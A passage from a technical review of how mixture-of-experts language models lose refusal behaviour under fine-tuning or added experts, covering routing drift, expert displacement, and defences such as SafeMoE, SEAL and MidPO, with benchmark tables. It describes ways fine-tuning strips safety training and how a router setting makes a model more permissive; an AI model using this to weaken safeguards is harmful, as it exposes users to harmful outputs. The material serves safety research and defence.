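The expert trained only on mathematics is the best available example of a new expert weakening refusal while the old feed-forward networks stay unchanged. Attention was also frozen at this stage, so neither it nor the anchor made up for the loss. Scores also fell on two other tests of harmful requests, from 21.8 to 13.5 on TrustLLM and from 68.4 to 53.3 on WildGuard. The score rose from 13.3 to 21.7 on a fourth test, a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks.

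Displacement is only one possible cause, because BAR also trains the model's input embeddings and output layer at this stage. If both experts run on every token, as all five do in the finished BAR model, the new expert can reduce the anchor's weight but can't stop it from running. The paper doesn't report how the router divided the weight between them on harmful requests.

Part of the fall in the mathematics model's HarmBench score may also come from confused replies rather than harmful ones. Its IFEval score dropped from 77.8 to 30.1, so it had become much worse at following instructions of any kind. Another model in the same paper, made by averaging the weights of several separately trained models, barely functioned and scored 0 on MMLU. It scored 11.9 on HarmBench, which suggests that the scoring doesn't count nonsense as a refusal.

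The other two experts didn't weaken refusal in this test. Code training raised the HarmBench score by 9 points. Tool-use training raised it by 36, but that model also handled only 62.8% of the harmless requests properly, so it may have been declining more requests of every kind. Adding an expert without refusal training evidently doesn't always make a model less safe, and the effect seems to depend heavily on what the expert learns to do instead.

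Mixing in general data gave all three models higher HarmBench scores than the original. Morrison and colleagues don't explain why the original model's own training data made its successors safer. The original's final training stage, reinforcement learning on following precise instructions, may have eroded some refusals that the data then restored. The original was also weak at refusing harmful requests. A strongly aligned model could lose more, and its losses would be easier to interpret.

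### Models with a dedicated safety expert

BAR can also join separately trained experts into one model, much as earlier methods did. Branch-Train-MiX trains whole copies of a model on different subjects, then uses their feed-forward networks as the experts in a single MoE model. *FlexOlmo* (2025) trains experts separately on different datasets and combines them with a router that uses information about each expert's subject. Morrison and colleagues describe both as methods for pretraining, the stage before a model learns to refuse.

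The full BAR model combines the anchor with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The safety expert was first trained on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. After the experts were joined, everything except the router was frozen, and the router was trained on 5% of the instruction data, sampled from every subject, including safety.

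| Experts in the model | HarmBench | Average of five safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.8 | 51.3 |
| Anchor and mathematics | 62.5 | 69.5 |
| + code | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| + tool use | 62.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| Anchor and safety only | 92.8 | 94.6 |

The last two rows come closest to showing whether other experts weaken a safety expert. A model with only the anchor and the safety expert scored 92.8 on HarmBench, and the model with three more experts scored 90.0. The average over the five tests, one of which measures whether the model answers harmless requests, hardly changed. Replacing one expert with a better one while keeping the others fixed also had little effect on the HarmBench score, which went from 88.8 to 89.1 with a better mathematics expert and from 90.9 to 89.1 with a better code expert.

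These results are reassuring about one way of adding experts, in which the router trained on safety examples after the experts were combined and so could learn where to send harmful requests. Because the safety expert was added last, the main sequence doesn't test what happens when a developer later adds a mathematics expert and trains the router only on mathematics.

All five experts also run on every token by default, so the router cannot skip any of them. But Morrison and colleagues also tested smaller numbers of active experts, both in router training and in the final model. They compared BAR with a five-expert Branch-Train-MiX model built from the same subjects.

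| Active experts per token | BAR, safety average | BAR, mathematics | Branch-Train-MiX, safety average | Branch-Train-MiX, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 12.2 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 23.4 | 94.6 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 19.5 | 93.7 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 55.1 | 93.9 | 59.0 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 56.2 | 93.9 | 62.1 |

When only one expert is active, a token routed elsewhere gets nothing from the safety expert. Even so, BAR's safety average fell by only 7.5 points, while its mathematics score lost more than three quarters of its value. Safety may have held up better because the router reliably sent harmful requests to the safety expert. The other experts may also have refused many of these requests, since they had trained on the general data too. The paper doesn't report which experts received the harmful requests, so both explanations remain possible.

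Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training protects safety because later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can't overwrite it. Their safety scores support this only modestly. BAR averaged 94.0, compared with 93.1 for a dense model that learned the subjects one after another and 92.8 for one retrained on all of them together.

### New experts that make a model safer

Displacement can also help safety. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*UpSafe°C*, 2025) started with aligned dense models and chose the few layers whose hidden states best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In those layers they froze the original feed-forward network and added copies of it as safety experts. They first trained the copies on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, while blocking the original network. Then they froze all the experts and trained only the router to send harmful requests to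 the copies and harmless ones to the original, using the same 1,000 harmful requests and 915 harmless ones.

On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers that did not get the judge's worst rating rose from 65.2% to 90.8%. The share was 77.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 74.0% with the added experts but only one stage of training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 40.4% to 72.4%, but the model's score for answering harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 96.4 to 82.0.

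Some of this improvement comes from the extra safety training rather than from routing. Sun and colleagues also added a setting that raises or lowers the router's scores for the safety experts after training. Shifting it towards the original network makes the model more permissive without changing any expert. A router that learned to favour a new mathematics expert could have a similar effect by accident.

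Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, give a more extreme example of how much the router's training data can matter. They trained 18 LoRA experts for Mistral-7B entirely on unsafe answers, each for a different kind of harm. They then froze the experts and trained only the router on 800 answers that were safe but still informative. A judge model rated 90.8% of the resulting model's answers as safe, compared with 17.4% for the original Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B directly on the same 800 answers barely changed its safety score.

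The comparison with the original model doesn't isolate the router's effect, because the experts are new as well. The experts' training also mattered. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues replaced four unsafe experts with four trained on a stock refusal and used the same 800 answers to train the router, the model refused almost everything. Still, the main result means that nobody can judge an expanded model's safety from its experts' training data alone, because even experts trained only on unsafe answers can produce mostly safe ones if the router is trained to combine them for that purpose. Router rows trained only on a new, harmless task don't get this safety training.

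To test displacement directly, researchers could freeze an aligned MoE model such as OLMoE, add experts and router rows for one harmless subject, and compare refusals by subject before and after. They could then block the new experts and unblock them layer by layer to see where refusals disappear. They could also compare new experts that began as copies of aligned ones with new experts that had no refusal training.

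## Can harmful requests change path when experts and router are frozen?

Harmful requests can change path if training changes something that a token passes through before it reaches the router. The router's scores depend on both its own weights and the token's hidden state $h$. If a developer freezes every expert and router but fine-tunes the attention layers, $h$ changes, and the same router can choose different experts.

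### How far the hidden state has to move

Let $w_B$ and $w_C$ be the router's rows for two experts, where B is the last expert to be selected and C is the first to miss out. If training changes the hidden state by a vector $\delta$, B's lead over C becomes

$$(w_B - w_C)\cdot(h + \delta) = (w_B - w_C)\cdot h + (w_B - w_C)\cdot\delta$$

Suppose B leads by 0.2 and the two rows differ by a vector of length 2. The lead shrinks fastest if $\delta$ points directly against $w_B - w_C$, and in that case it shrinks by twice the length of $\delta$. A change of length 0.1 therefore closes the gap, and a slightly longer one puts C in B's place. In general, the shortest change that closes the gap is

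$$\|\delta\|_{\min} = \frac{\text{B's lead over C}}{\|w_B - w_C\|}$$

In a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, a change in a random direction typically moves the lead only 1/45 as much as a change of the same length in the worst direction ($\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$). A random change would therefore need a length of about 4.5 to have the same effect as a worst-direction change of length 0.1. Fine-tuning doesn't move hidden states at random, but the length of a change alone doesn't determine whether it will reroute a token.

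Changes also carry over from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to the vector that the next one receives. Training the attention in the first layer can alter the scores in every router after it. Once one router selects expert C instead of B, that layer's output changes, and the next router's input moves further from what it was.

The same thing can happen when a developer freezes the attention layers and adds new experts. If a new expert displaces an old one in layer 5, the token leaves layer 5 with a different vector. The router in layer 6 may then choose different old experts, even if layer 6 has no new experts.

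### How often routes change under a frozen router

The best count of routing changes comes from a study of continual pretraining, in which a model keeps learning to predict text from a new source. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) compared their own design with an ordinary MoE model that has 500 million active parameters and selects 3 of 24 experts in each layer. They trained this baseline separately on books, mathematics, code and German, using half a billion tokens of each and no old data. They then compared which experts each token of the new text reached before and after training.

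When the routers were frozen and everything else was trained, 21.7% of expert selections changed, compared with 30.7% when the routers were trained too. Freezing the routers therefore prevented less than a third of the routing drift. The rest came from changes in the routers' inputs.

Much of this drift has little to do with the new subject. When Chu and colleagues continued training on the original kind of text, 11% of the selections still changed.

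Routing looks more stable in the average layer than it does across the whole model. Nearly four fifths of the selections stayed the same after half a billion tokens of unfamiliar text, which is a lot for a model protected only by its frozen routers. But that figure is an average over 24 layers. If each layer changed independently, only about 3 tokens in 1,000 would keep the same experts in every layer. Real layers don't change independently, so the true share is probably higher, but a typical token almost certainly met a different expert in at least one layer.

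The experts were training too, so they could adapt to the tokens that newly reached them, which frozen experts can't do. In another test, Chu and colleagues gave each token the routing of a different token from the same text, without any training. The model's average prediction error rose by 4.47 nats, a huge increase, so experts can perform very badly on tokens that don't suit them. Routing drift during training is much milder because it mostly swaps experts that already had similar scores.

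The counts also cover text from the new subject rather than old text, and none of these models had learned to refuse. The counts show that routes change when routers are frozen, but not how often this happens to harmful requests.

Routing can be far less stable than this in other settings. *AME-TS* (2026) tracked the top-scoring expert for a fixed set of inputs while a model that forecasts time series, such as sales figures, was fine-tuned. In a standard MoE, routing consistency fell from about 0.73 to about 0.40, although this measure doesn't separate changes in the router from changes in its inputs. A version whose pretraining had guided experts to specialise in recognisable patterns in the data kept most of its routing, even when fine-tuning continued without that guidance. Stability may therefore depend on how the experts first specialised.

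### Measuring drift on harmful requests

Kim and colleagues, whose experiments took OLMoE's harmfulness score from 0 to 62, also measured what happened to the routing of harmful requests during that training. They call the change "safety routing drift". For a harmful request $x$, they compare the router's probabilities in the aligned model, $p$, with those in the fine-tuned model, $p'$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

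$$d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

This measure has the same form as StaR-MoE's routing penalty, so it is zero when the two models' routing matches, and it covers all $N$ experts, not just the selected ones. Kim and colleagues measured it at the last token of each request in JailbreakBench.

They fine-tuned each of three models twice, once on the harmless Alpaca instructions and once on the dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples. Drift and harmfulness rose together in all six runs. The table gives the correlation $r$ between the two during training, with its p-value.

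| Model | Harmless data: $r$ | p | Harmful data: $r$ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.982 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.968 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.898 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.945 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.935 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.993 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In every model, Kim and colleagues added LoRA parameters only to the attention layers and kept the experts and routers frozen, so all the drift in these runs came from changes in hidden states. In OLMoE, the additions went into two attention matrices per layer, those that produce "queries" and "values", which help determine where a token draws information from and what it takes. These additions contain about a million trainable numbers, or 0.015% of the model.

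The correlations are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The p-values match a calculation that treats the 11 checkpoints in each run as independent observations, but each checkpoint continues from the previous one. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate strongly. If one grew with the square root of the number of steps and the other with the square of that number, they would correlate at 0.86 over 11 evenly spaced checkpoints, with a p-value below 0.001, even if neither affected the other. A comparison across many separate runs with the same number of steps would be more informative.

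The drift was also very small, at about 0.003 or less in all six runs and about 0.001 in OLMoE. By the bound that Guo and colleagues used for StaR-MoE, a divergence of 0.0012 means at most 2.5% of the routing probability has moved. Reweighting the same experts by so little seems unlikely to take a model from 0 to 62. If routing was responsible, most of the effect probably came from experts being swapped near the top-$k$ cutoff, repeated across layers. Kim and colleagues don't report how many experts entered or left the top $k$.

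### Penalising the drift

SafeMoE, the defence that Kim and colleagues built on this finding, adds their drift measure to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{l}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r^{(l)}_{\text{aligned}}(x)}{\tau}\right) \,\Big\|\; \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r^{(l)}(x)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

The two expectations are averages over a set of harmful requests and over the model's layers. The method works as follows:

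1. Before fine-tuning, run the aligned model on 100 harmful requests and store the router's scores for the last token of each request in every layer.
2. Fine-tune on the new task as usual.
3. After each pass through the data, insert training steps that reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, then return to the new task.

The requests have no answers attached, so the model never trains on a written refusal. Alternating between the two objectives takes less compute than calculating both at every step. On OLMoE, the penalty added 17 seconds (2.1%) to a run of about 13 minutes.

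The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the penalty concentrates on the top experts. In the earlier four-expert layer, A and B together hold 86% of the probability. Dividing all the scores by 0.5 raises that to 97%, so changes in C and D hardly affect the penalty. Kim and colleagues chose the smallest $\tau$ that lowered accuracy on the new task by no more than 1%.

The table gives harmfulness scores on JailbreakBench. The first three models were trained on a task plus 500 harmful examples, and the larger models were trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

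| Model | Fine-tuning data | Aligned | Fine-tuned | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries + harmful | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE | Database queries + harmful | 0 | 64 | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries + harmful | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Database queries + harmful | 3 | 37 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries + harmful | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Database queries + harmful | 0 | 72 | 4 |
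| gpt-oss-20b | Harmful only | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harmful only | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Harmful only | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Harmful only | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Harmful only | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The effect was similarly large on HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests, where the penalty lowered OLMoE's score from 79.7 to 6.3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's from 83.0 to 3.3. Neither set consists of disguised requests. The models still learned their new tasks, with OLMoE scoring 48.9 on summaries with the penalty and 49.3 without it.

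Four defences designed for dense models did worse on all six task mixtures. One of them, SafeInstr, adds safe examples to the fine-tuning data. It left OLMoE at 46 on the summary mixture but brought Qwen1.5-MoE down to 11, so ordinary safety data can still provide much of the protection in some models. Another, SafeDelta, edits the weights after fine-tuning. It brought OLMoE down to 13 but left DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 47.

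Kim and colleagues also trained all of OLMoE's parameters, including its experts and routers. The harmfulness score rose to 58 without the penalty and to 2 with it. The penalty made training take 2.3% longer.

### Was the routing responsible?

Kim and colleagues' main results don't establish their conclusion that routing is central to the safety of MoE models. With the router frozen, training can reduce the penalty only by changing the attention layers so that hidden states on harmful requests move back towards those of the aligned model. This restores the routing, but also part of the input to everything else, including later attention layers, the selected experts and the final step that picks the first word of the answer. The model might therefore keep refusing because its hidden states still represent the request as they used to, with stable routing as a by-product.

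The penalty constrains only part of the hidden state. Each of OLMoE's routers has 64 rows, so it responds to at most 64 directions in the 2,048-dimensional hidden state. But the penalty applies in all 16 layers and to 100 requests, which gives roughly 100,000 conditions on about a million trainable parameters. Meeting them could preserve much of how the attention layers process harmful requests in general.

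The loss of refusal could even cause the routing drift, rather than result from it. Wang and colleagues suggested, based on routing in gpt-oss-20b, that hidden states in later layers may reflect the output a model is about to produce. Such information would matter most at the last token of a request. If fine-tuning led the model to comply with a harmful request, its hidden states at that token would change, which would change the routing.

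The pattern across layers fits all of these explanations. Drift in OLMoE was much larger in the upper layers, and applying the penalty only to the upper eight layers worked about as well as applying it to all 16. Kim and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models typically distinguish harmful content after their middle layers. But changes in hidden states accumulate with depth, so upper routers should drift more regardless of content. A penalty on an upper layer also constrains attention in every layer below it, because those layers all affect that router's input, while a penalty on the lowest layers leaves the rest of the model free. The upper layers would therefore be the better place for the penalty even if routing had no effect on refusal.

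The run that trained all the parameters is somewhat better evidence for routing, because the router could reduce the penalty by adjusting its own weights, without restoring the hidden states. The model went back to refusing almost everything, even though its experts had also trained on harmful examples. However, the penalty's training steps could also change the experts and attention layers, and the paper doesn't separate these effects. The result also covers only one model and one task.

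In the slides for *SafeMoE*, the version of the work presented at ICLR 2026, Kim and colleagues describe a more direct test. They gave fine-tuned models from several points in training the routing weights of the initial aligned model, left the fine-tuned parameters unchanged, and found that harmfulness fell. This is the strongest sign that routing contributes to the damage, because restoring the old routes should not have helped if drift were only a symptom.

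It is unclear how much the routing change contributes, because the slides chart the reduction without numbers and omit whether the researchers restored the routing for the answer's tokens as well as the request's. Restoring the old routes runs the original experts again, which also brings back some of the old hidden states in later layers. That is a legitimate effect of routing, but it means the test doesn't show which experts matter.

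To help test whether the penalty protects refusals by preserving routing, researchers could replace the router's matrix in the penalty with a random matrix of the same size. Training would then preserve 64 arbitrary directions of the hidden state instead of the 64 that determine the routes. Routing would have no special role if this protected refusals just as well, but the case for routing would be much stronger if it failed to protect them.

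Kim and colleagues also use "safety-critical" loosely, to mean the experts with the highest probability on harmful requests. They did not mask these experts to see whether refusal depends on them. After training with the penalty, the experts received even more probability than in the original aligned model, which the researchers offer as a reason why Qwen1.5-MoE ended up slightly safer than it began. But Siddiky and colleagues found that high activity on harmful requests is weak evidence that an expert supports refusal.

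### Attention can cause forgetting without changing any route

Attention also affects which inputs have to share an expert. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this effect is the main reason MoE models forget, even when the work is spread evenly across their experts.

An attention layer has several "heads", each of which gathers different information from other tokens. The model combines their results into one vector, and the router scores that vector as a whole. Chen and colleagues used simple classifiers to recover several properties of a token from the router's input, including the text's subject and stance and the token's frequency and position. The router can't score these properties separately, so it has to choose experts for each combination, and there are far more combinations than experts.

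To measure how mixed an expert's workload is, they calculated the effective number of combinations it receives:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p(c)^2}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of the expert's old-task tokens that have combination $c$. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 4 for an expert that receives four combinations equally often, and 1.9 if one of them makes up 70% of its tokens and the other three make up 10% each.

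Training on different combinations changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so improving an expert on one combination did not protect its performance on the others. Experts with a higher $N_{\text{eff}}$ also lost more of their performance on old tasks. This is a correlation, and busy, general-purpose experts might also be easier to damage for other reasons.

Chen and colleagues then changed the design to MH-MoE, which cuts the vector into slices and gives each slice its own router and small experts. They trained it on TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes Python code and school arithmetic, and compared it with LoRAMoE, which routes the whole vector. The table gives the average final score and average loss on earlier tasks.

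| Base model | Method | Final score | Loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | LoRAMoE | 37.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | LoRAMoE with more experts | 43.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MH-MoE | 46.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRAMoE | 55.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MH-MoE | 56.9 | 5.1 |

The LoRAMoE version in the second row controls for the number of routes. It selects 5 of 26 experts, which gives 65,780 possible sets, close to MH-MoE's 65,536 possible paths, and the two have about the same number of parameters. MH-MoE still lost less than half as much on earlier tasks (4.5 points against 9.3), so most of the reduction in forgetting came from splitting the vector rather than from having more routes. But its lead in final score shrank from 8.9 points to 3.6 once LoRAMoE had more experts. On the larger model, the gain in retention nearly disappeared, and O-LoRA, a method without routing, forgot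 only slightly more than MH-MoE did (5.4 points). It isn't clear that the problem is serious in models of the size that companies deploy.

In this paper, attention causes forgetting by producing inputs that the router can't separate, rather than through changes to its own weights. Unrelated material then reaches the same expert, and training overwrites part of what that expert learned. Freezing the experts would stop this expert drift, so it doesn't explain the rise in harmfulness in Kim and colleagues' main runs, where the experts never changed.

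It does support the concern, raised under the topic account, that training an expert on harmless material could weaken refusals on the same subject without changing any route. Neither freezing the router nor penalizing routing drift would directly prevent that.

The finding may help explain how harmless fine-tuning of the attention layers could reroute harmful requests when the experts are frozen. The router scores one combined vector, so a change to attention that helps with the new task, such as a new answer format, can also alter the scores of tokens from harmful requests. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

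### Applying the drift measure to an added expert

The number of experts in Kim and colleagues' models stayed the same. Their measure also works for a model that gains an expert, if we assign the new expert a probability of zero before it was added. This follows from the measure's definition, although the paper doesn't derive it.

Suppose the old experts' scores don't change and the new expert takes a share $q$ of the router's probability. Each old expert's probability then falls from $p_i$ to $(1-q)\,p_i$, and the drift is

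$$d = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{(1-q)\,p_i} = -\ln(1-q)$$

The new expert adds nothing to the sum because its old probability was zero. In the earlier example, N joins the four-expert layer with a score of 1.8 and displaces B. N gets 30.4% of the probability, so the drift is $-\ln(0.696) = 0.36$.

The formula contains only $q$, so drift doesn't show whether any expert lost its place, or which one. If the layer selected three experts instead of two, B would keep running and the drift would still be 0.36. With two selected, N displaces B once N's score passes 1.5, where the drift is 0.28, so B would still run at a drift of 0.27 but not at 0.29.

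The size of the drift also doesn't measure danger. The example's drift of 0.36 is more than a hundred times the largest value in Kim and colleagues' charts, where harmfulness rose by tens of points. Yet the expanded layer might be perfectly safe if N refuses as readily as B did.

The order of the two models in the formula also matters. If the expanded model came first, the sum would include N's new probability divided by its old probability of zero, so the result would be infinite no matter how rarely N ran.

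Anyone testing an expanded model should therefore also measure how often each safety-relevant expert is still among the top $k$ on harmful requests, and how much weight it gets when selected. Researchers could estimate the risk before training by dividing each such expert's lead over the first excluded expert by the length of the difference between their router rows. This gives the request's distance from being rerouted. A request with a distance of 0.1 would be much easier to reroute than one with a distance of 0.6, which is the distance for B and C in the original four-expert layer if their rows also differ by a vector of length 2.

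## What can keep harmful requests under aligned control as the model learns?

Freezing the aligned experts stops training from damaging them directly, but the model can still lose its refusals if training changes the router's weights or the hidden states that the router reads. It can also lose them if a new expert that never learned to refuse displaces an aligned one.

The table shows which of these causes each protection addresses. "Partly" means the protection can reduce the loss of refusals but doesn't reliably prevent it. Most entries about new experts are inferences, because researchers have mainly tested these protections in models with a fixed number of experts.

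| Protection | Router's weights change | Hidden states change | New expert displaces an aligned one | New expert never learned to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the router | yes | no | no | no |
| Penalise routing drift on harmful requests | yes | yes | untested | no |
| Align the shared experts | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Give a safety expert its own weight | no | no | yes | partly |
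| Train experts for imperfect routing | partly | partly | no | no |
| Include refusals in the new expert's training | no | no | partly | yes |

### Freezing the router

Chu and colleagues' experiment showed that freezing the router prevents only part of the routing drift, because the hidden states can still change. Developers who add a new expert also can't freeze the whole router, because they have to train at least that expert's row.

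Freezing the router can also make it harder for the model to learn. In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested freezing the router during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good answers so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones. To save time, developers often have the model write a large batch of answers, then update it several times on that batch. Each update weights a token by the ratio between its probability under the current model and under the version that wrote it. If an update sends the token to different experts, this ratio can jump and destabilise training. Earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that about 10% of the selected experts change after an update.

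They tried three ways of holding the routes still:

- freezing the router
- copying the older version's router scores, which fixes both the selected experts and their weights
- reusing the older version's choice of experts while the current router sets the weights

None of these methods improved training stability satisfactorily. The researchers argue that a frozen router can't adapt to the new objective and that reusing old routes restricts exploration. But their evidence is training curves for one small model, which had eight experts per layer, selected one per token, and was trained on a number puzzle called Countdown. The curves don't show how much freezing would impair learning in a large model that selects eight experts per token. Kim and colleagues' models learned to summarise dialogues and write database queries with their routers frozen, so the effect of freezing probably depends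 on the kind of training.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, RSPO, lets the router change but reduces the influence of tokens whose routing has shifted. For each token, it compares the routing probabilities $r$ of the $K$ experts selected in each of the $L$ layers by the older version:

$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\ln r^{\text{new}}_{l,k} - \ln r^{\text{old}}_{l,k}\right|\right)$$

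If each of these probabilities rises or falls by a factor of 1.25, $\gamma$ is 0.8, and RSPO multiplies the token's ratio by 0.8. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, RSPO averaged 77.1 on five mathematics tests, compared with 76.4 for each of the two best existing methods and 74.2 for the model before this training. The lead is small, and none of the tests measures refusal.

RSPO would also be a poor safeguard for refusals because it compares each version of the model with a recent one. Many small shifts, each penalized only lightly, could add up to a large one. SafeMoE's penalty is better suited because it compares every version with the original aligned model on harmful requests. StaR-MoE and SAME also hold old inputs near their old routes, but a developer would have to add harmful requests to the records these methods keep.

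### Strengthening the experts that always run

Another approach is to strengthen refusal in the parts of the model that process every token. Meng and colleagues did this with SEAL (Shared Expert ALignment), which trains LoRA additions to the shared experts and freezes everything else. The additions make up 0.06% to 0.25% of the parameters in the four models they tested.

The training data are 41,251 pairs of answers to safety-related requests, with one answer in each pair marked as safer. SEAL learns from them through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss:

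$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_s$ the safer answer and $y_u$ the less safe one. $\pi$ is an answer's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the original model, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. SEAL sets $\beta$ to 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69, when the two models are identical. If training doubles the probability of the safer answer and halves the probability of the less safe one, the loss falls to 0.63.

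Meng and colleagues report the attack success rate, the percentage of requests that a judge model, GPT-5-nano, classified as answered. The table shows this rate with and without SEAL. For the fourth column, they switched off routed-expert neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful examples.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Plain requests, routed neurons off | After harmful fine-tuning |
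|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 74.2 → 13.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 39.4 → 14.8 | 86.9 → 74.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 48.0 → 25.5 | 77.8 → 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 5.9 → 13.2 | 53.2 → 47.1 |

The results with routed neurons switched off come closest to testing what happens when experts are bypassed. Switching off these neurons removed part of whatever the experts contributed to refusal, but the same experts still ran, so this isn't rerouting. In three of the models, the strengthened shared experts made up for much of the loss.

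In Qwen3.5, however, SEAL more than doubled the attack success rate when the routed neurons were off. That model's shared expert is 512 neurons wide, about a tenth as wide as in Qwen1.5-MoE, so it has less capacity to compensate for the disabled neurons. Meng and colleagues also suggest that training the shared expert may have altered the routing. This is plausible even though SEAL doesn't modify the router, because the shared expert's output becomes part of the hidden state that later routers take as input. A protection that doesn't depend on routing can therefore still cause routing drift.

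SEAL gave much less protection against harmful fine-tuning, which trained the whole model, including the shared experts. These experts always run, but they can only preserve refusals if later training leaves them intact. A developer could freeze them after applying SEAL and before teaching the model new tasks, but Meng and colleagues didn't test SEAL on a sequence of new tasks.

Even a frozen shared expert doesn't guarantee refusal. In the earlier example where N displaced B, the layer's total push towards refusal fell from 0.44 to 0.05. If a shared expert added a constant 0.4, the total would fall from 0.84 to 0.45, which is still as strong as the original 0.44. But if N pushed against refusal with a strength of 1 instead of having no effect, the total would fall to about zero. The shared expert's push could also weaken if training changed the hidden states it receives.

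Training the shared experts worked better than training routed ones with about the same number of trainable parameters. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the attack success rate on plain requests was 22.2% after training routed experts and 13.1% after training shared experts with SEAL++, a variant that discourages changes to neurons already linked to safety. Training both lowered it to 8.2%. When the researchers switched off neurons in both kinds of expert, the rates were 25.9% after training routed experts, 16.6% after training shared experts and 4.8% after training both.

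According to the paper's abstract, the 4.8% came from combining SEAL with a router-level defence. But the experiment that produced it trained shared and routed experts together, and the paper's discussion lists combinations with router-level defences as future work. It is therefore unknown whether adding SafeMoE's penalty to SEAL would protect refusals better than either method alone.

SEAL lowered the models' average score on five capability benchmarks by at most 0.7 points, and SEAL++ by at most 1.4. These benchmarks don't test whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests, the most likely side effect of this kind of training. SEAL also can't help models without shared experts, such as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

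### Giving a safety expert its own weight

A developer can also add a dedicated safety expert that always runs but contributes more to some requests than to others. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *MidPO*, built such a system on a dense model, Alpaca-7B. They trained one LoRA expert on preferences for safe answers and another on preferences for helpful ones, then added both to the original weights $W_0$:

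$$y = W_0 h + \alpha(h)\, B_{\text{safe}} A_{\text{safe}}\, h + \beta(h)\, B_{\text{help}} A_{\text{help}}\, h$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each lie between 0 and 1. A small router calculates each from its own score, and they don't have to sum to one, so giving the helpfulness expert more weight doesn't reduce the safety expert's weight. Adding a third expert in the same way wouldn't reduce it either.

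Qi and colleagues then froze both experts and trained only the router. For each request, the preferred answer in the training data was the more helpful of two if a safety model rated it safe enough, and the less helpful one otherwise. A further penalty pushed $\alpha$ towards 0 and $\beta$ towards 1, so that the safety expert would contribute mainly when needed to match these preferences.

MidPO scored best on both safety and helpfulness on two of three test sets. On the third, WildGuardMix, its helpfulness score was 0.04 below that of Safe RLHF, an established method for balancing the two goals. One of the two safety scores is weak evidence because the safety model that produced it had also sorted the router's training data. GPT-4o, a separate model, produced the other.

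Drift in the weighting could weaken the safety expert's contribution even if its parameters stayed the same. Under the formula, a score of 2 gives the expert a weight of 0.88. If later training lowered the score to −1, the weight would fall to 0.27, and the expert would contribute less than a third as much as before for the same hidden state.

This decline would be gradual. A shift of 0.1 in the score changes $\alpha$ by at most 0.025, whereas under top-$k$ routing the same shift can entirely remove an expert near the cutoff. But $\alpha$ can get arbitrarily close to zero. If a developer kept training the router on a harmless task with the same penalty, the penalty would keep lowering $\alpha$, and the safety expert could also lose its influence on harmful requests with similar hidden states.

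Keeping harmful requests in the router's training data would counteract this. Setting a minimum value for $\alpha$ would also help, but it would give the safety expert more influence on harmless requests, which could make the model less helpful.

### Training experts to cope with imperfect routing

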